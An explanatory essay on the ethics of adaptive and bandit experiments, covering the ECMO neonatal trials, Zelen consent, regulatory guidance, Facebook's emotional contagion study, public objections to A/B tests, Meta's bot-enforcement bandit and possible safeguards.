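The first infant was randomly assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional care and died, which raised the odds of assigning the next infant to ECMO to three to one. The next eight were all assigned to ECMO and survived, and the randomisation ended. Two more infants then received ECMO and survived, bringing the totals to 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and none out of one on conventional care.

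Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO improved survival. Many doctors disagreed, because the trial provided almost no evidence of how infants fared without ECMO. The only infant on conventional care was the sickest in the study, according to critics whose comments appeared alongside the paper. The same journal published a report from another hospital where all 15 infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve infants died, there would be a one in twelve chance that it was the control infant. An exact test that allowed for the urn gave a one-sided p-value of 0.051.

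The case for ECMO therefore depended on the claim that at least 80% of such infants would die without it. Bartlett and colleagues based this on past patients at their own and other hospitals, but did not publish their own hospital's records.

The lack of controls was a likely result of the design. If every infant on ECMO survives and every infant on conventional care dies, each outcome adds an ECMO ball. The chance of conventional care is then 1/2 for the first infant, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 by the tenth. On average two of the ten get conventional care, and the chance that at most one does is 36%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut the chance of having at most one control to 13%. If three controls had all died and nine ECMO infants had all survived, the probability of a coincidence would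 have been one in 220 instead of one in twelve.

Kundu and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. If a rule gives only finitely many patients the worse treatment, the estimate of that treatment's effect stops changing and never converges to the true value, however long the trial runs.

The trial also handled consent unusually. Following a proposal by the statistician Marvin Zelen, the investigators randomised infants first and asked for consent only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO. They wanted to avoid offering distraught parents a treatment that their child might then not get. As a result, the parents of the control infant had no say in whether their child took part.

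### The trials that followed

Doctors in Boston thought the evidence was too weak to make ECMO routine, but they also feared that a long trial would cost lives. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes their design, which split infants evenly between two treatments until four had died on one, then gave all later infants the other. Ware preferred this to gradually shifting the odds because it avoided a long period in which an occasional infant would be assigned a treatment that already looked worse.

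In the randomised phase, all nine infants on ECMO survived and four of the ten on conventional care died. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. The investigators had expected about eight deaths among ten infants on conventional care, because 11 of 13 comparable infants at the same hospitals had died in 1982 and 1983. The lower death rate on conventional care in the trial supports the doctors who had distrusted Michigan's historical comparison.

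Berry (1989) argued in *Ethics and ECMO* that the evidence before the trial was already strong enough to make randomising infants to conventional care unethical. Others thought that randomisation should have continued after the fourth death. The federal office that oversaw research ethics also reprimanded the Boston hospital for using Zelen's consent method, as Truog recounts in *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*.

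British doctors still found the evidence inconclusive, partly because both American trials had used adaptive designs. From 1993 to 1995 they randomised 185 infants at 55 hospitals in a conventional trial. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* gives the survival rates as 68% with ECMO and 41% without. The monitoring committee stopped the trial early. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) found in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that the benefit persisted at age four.

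Of the 92 British infants in the conventional group, 38 survived. At the ECMO group's rate, about 62 would have. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, say that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. Michigan's design spared perhaps five infants conventional care, compared with splitting its twelve infants evenly. But its result did not settle the question, and far more infants later received conventional care in trials meant to settle it. An even split might not have settled it either, because the study was so small. Clinical equipoise makes this problem worse, because a trial that persuades nobody leaves the experts divided, which then justifies another trial.

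### Later arguments and the regulators

Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?*, argue that the supposed ethical advantage of adaptive allocation is unfounded when a trial has only two treatments. Their view fits the loss of power described earlier. The case for adapting is stronger with several treatments. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* cites a leukaemia trial by Giles and colleagues that compared three drug combinations in patients aged 50 or over. Of 34 patients, five received the combination that produced no remissions, and 18 received the one that produced remissions most often.

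The number of people who will need the treatment later also matters. Almost everyone who will ever have coronary artery disease is outside any given trial, so a reliable answer does more good than slightly better care for participants. With a rare childhood cancer, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so much of the good the trial can do comes from treating them well.

Adaptive allocation also makes consent harder. Many patients struggle to understand even random assignment with fixed odds. A consent form that stated the current odds would reveal which treatment was ahead, and patients who could wait would have a reason to enrol later.

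Regulators accept adaptive allocation but don't require it on ethical grounds. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, says that adaptive allocation doesn't generally raise the false positive rate if the analysis accounts for it, and that it works best when outcomes arrive quickly. The agency expects sponsors to specify the allocation rule in advance and restrict who sees the interim results. The international drug regulators' draft guideline on adaptive designs, E20, which went out for comment in 2025, similarly asks sponsors to show that the trial will give reliable estimates, which the Michigan trial did not produce for conventional care.

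### Users who do not know they are in a test

A shop doesn't owe its visitors the best possible checkout page, so equipoise hardly constrains its experiments. But its visitors don't know they are in an experiment, unlike patients in a clinical trial, who normally do.

The best-known dispute over experimenting on users concerns Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 users during one week in January 2012. Facebook randomly hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points.

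The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without telling them. The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

Two of the three authors worked on the study from Cornell University, whose ethics board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. US rules on human research apply mainly to federally funded work and define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that hides posts to improve its own feed is therefore optimising a product, while a university that does the same to publish a finding is doing research.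 The user's experience is identical in both cases, so this distinction is a poor guide to what needs consent.

Bandits blur the line further because they may never end. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) consider the ethical questions about systems that experiment on users autonomously urgent because such systems could spread to transport and healthcare, and they warn that some common safeguards don't work well on them. A review board can read the plan for a four-week test of two web pages, but it can't do the same for a system that chooses among thousands of combinations and keeps changing the probability of showing each one.

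Thompson sampling also makes it hard to say who is in the experiment. Under ε-greedy, the company knows which users received a random variant, but under Thompson sampling every assignment is a random draw that serves both learning and profit, so every user is a subject for as long as the system runs. If the shop never removed its allocation floor, it would keep sending people to page A long after the data stopped being useful.

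### Objecting to the test itself

People often dislike experiments even when they accept everything being tested. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director tries to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Different participants read that the director prints the steps on doctors' badges, hangs up posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other and compares the results. Participants often rated the comparison as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone without testing it. The effect was as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge.

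In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) offered a simpler explanation, that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst variant. Someone who objects to posters, for example, will also object to a test that includes them. Heck and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation with 1,955 participants, who each rated two policies and an experiment comparing them. Many disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies.

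Companies can avoid objections to testing by keeping tests secret or by changing the product for everyone without a test, but neither protects users. If B turns out to be harmful, a test limits the harm to part of the traffic and shows that B was the cause. Still, people may have good reasons to object. Someone who imposes a policy takes responsibility for judging it to be right, whereas a test can look like an admission that nobody knows which policy is right and that users bear the risk of finding out.

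### How Meta justified testing without consent

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a contextual bandit that chooses how to respond to accounts that seem to be run by bots. On Instagram, its options included a warning, a CAPTCHA, a code sent by text message and a temporary ban. In 2023, Meta tested it against its older hand-written rules on about 1.09 million Instagram accounts and 990,000 Facebook accounts. Automated data collection fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no significant loss of user activity.

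Wilson and colleagues say they didn't ask for individual consent because they couldn't predict which accounts their classifiers would flag. They would have had to ask everyone on the platform or interrupt people at the moment of enforcement. They add that people who knew about the study might have behaved differently, and those who agreed to join might not have been typical. The team relied instead on "proxy consent", in which an institution agrees on behalf of its members. Meta's reviewers approved the work and noted that all users had accepted terms of service covering the investigation of suspicious activity.

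The practical reasons for not asking users beforehand are convincing, particularly because many of the subjects were trying to evade detection, but they don't rule out telling people afterwards. The argument for proxy consent is weaker. The company that agreed on users' behalf was also running the experiment and benefiting from it, whereas in the example that Wilson and colleagues cite, a university consents to measurements on its own campus network.

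The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, so up to about 100,000 of the Instagram accounts in the experiment may have belonged to ordinary users. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people whose heavy use resembles automation are so few that wrongly penalising them "doesn't meaningfully impact the global cost metrics". This is the problem of unequal burdens from the last section, and here the burden is a locked account. However, Instagram's old rules could only disable an account or do nothing, so the bandit gave some innocent users a milder penalty than they would otherwise have faced.

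### What safeguards would have changed

**Review before launch** would have helped most in the Michigan trial. The ethics board approved it, but a reviewer who calculated the 36% chance of ending with at most one control patient could have insisted on three pairs of balls. An independent review of the Facebook study could have required an opt-out. Later in 2014, Facebook announced stricter internal review for research on emotions and other personal subjects. For a bandit with no fixed plan, reviewers can approve the list of variants, the reward and the floor, and ask to review the system again when any of them changes.

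One **limit on which variants may enter** a test is to include only those the company would be willing to give everyone. This rule would have stopped the Facebook study, because Facebook had no evident wish to offer a feed with less of friends' good news. It would also have stopped the OkCupid experiment, disclosed in 2014, in which the dating site told some poorly matched pairs that they were a 90% match. It would have allowed both ECMO and conventional care, and most of Meta's penalties, although a stricter rule could have barred the system from disabling accounts as a way of exploring.

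Stopping rules need a minimum number of controls as well as an upper limit. The Michigan trial's rule ended randomisation after ten results in favour of ECMO, however few infants had received conventional care. Requiring three controls would have meant two more infants on conventional care and, by the investigators' estimates of survival, one or two more deaths. That is a serious harm, but a clear answer might have spared many of the infants in later trials. For a product, an end date or a renewal date forces someone to decide whether exploration is still worthwhile. Guardrail metrics can halt a harmful variant sooner. When a bug left some Instagram users stuck in an identity check, Meta's bandit stopped choosing that check two days after the problem appeared, but only because it had data from users who had been locked out.

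Disclosure would have affected users and parents more than the results. In Michigan and Boston, it would have meant telling the parents of control infants that a trial existed, and many would probably have demanded ECMO. Facebook could have told its subjects afterwards without affecting the data, and Meta could have told people whose accounts it had wrongly restricted. The shop can say on its website that it tests different versions of its pages, publish what it learns and let customers stay on the current page. If customers opt out before the shop assigns them a page, the comparison among the rest is still fair, though it may not apply to those who opted out.
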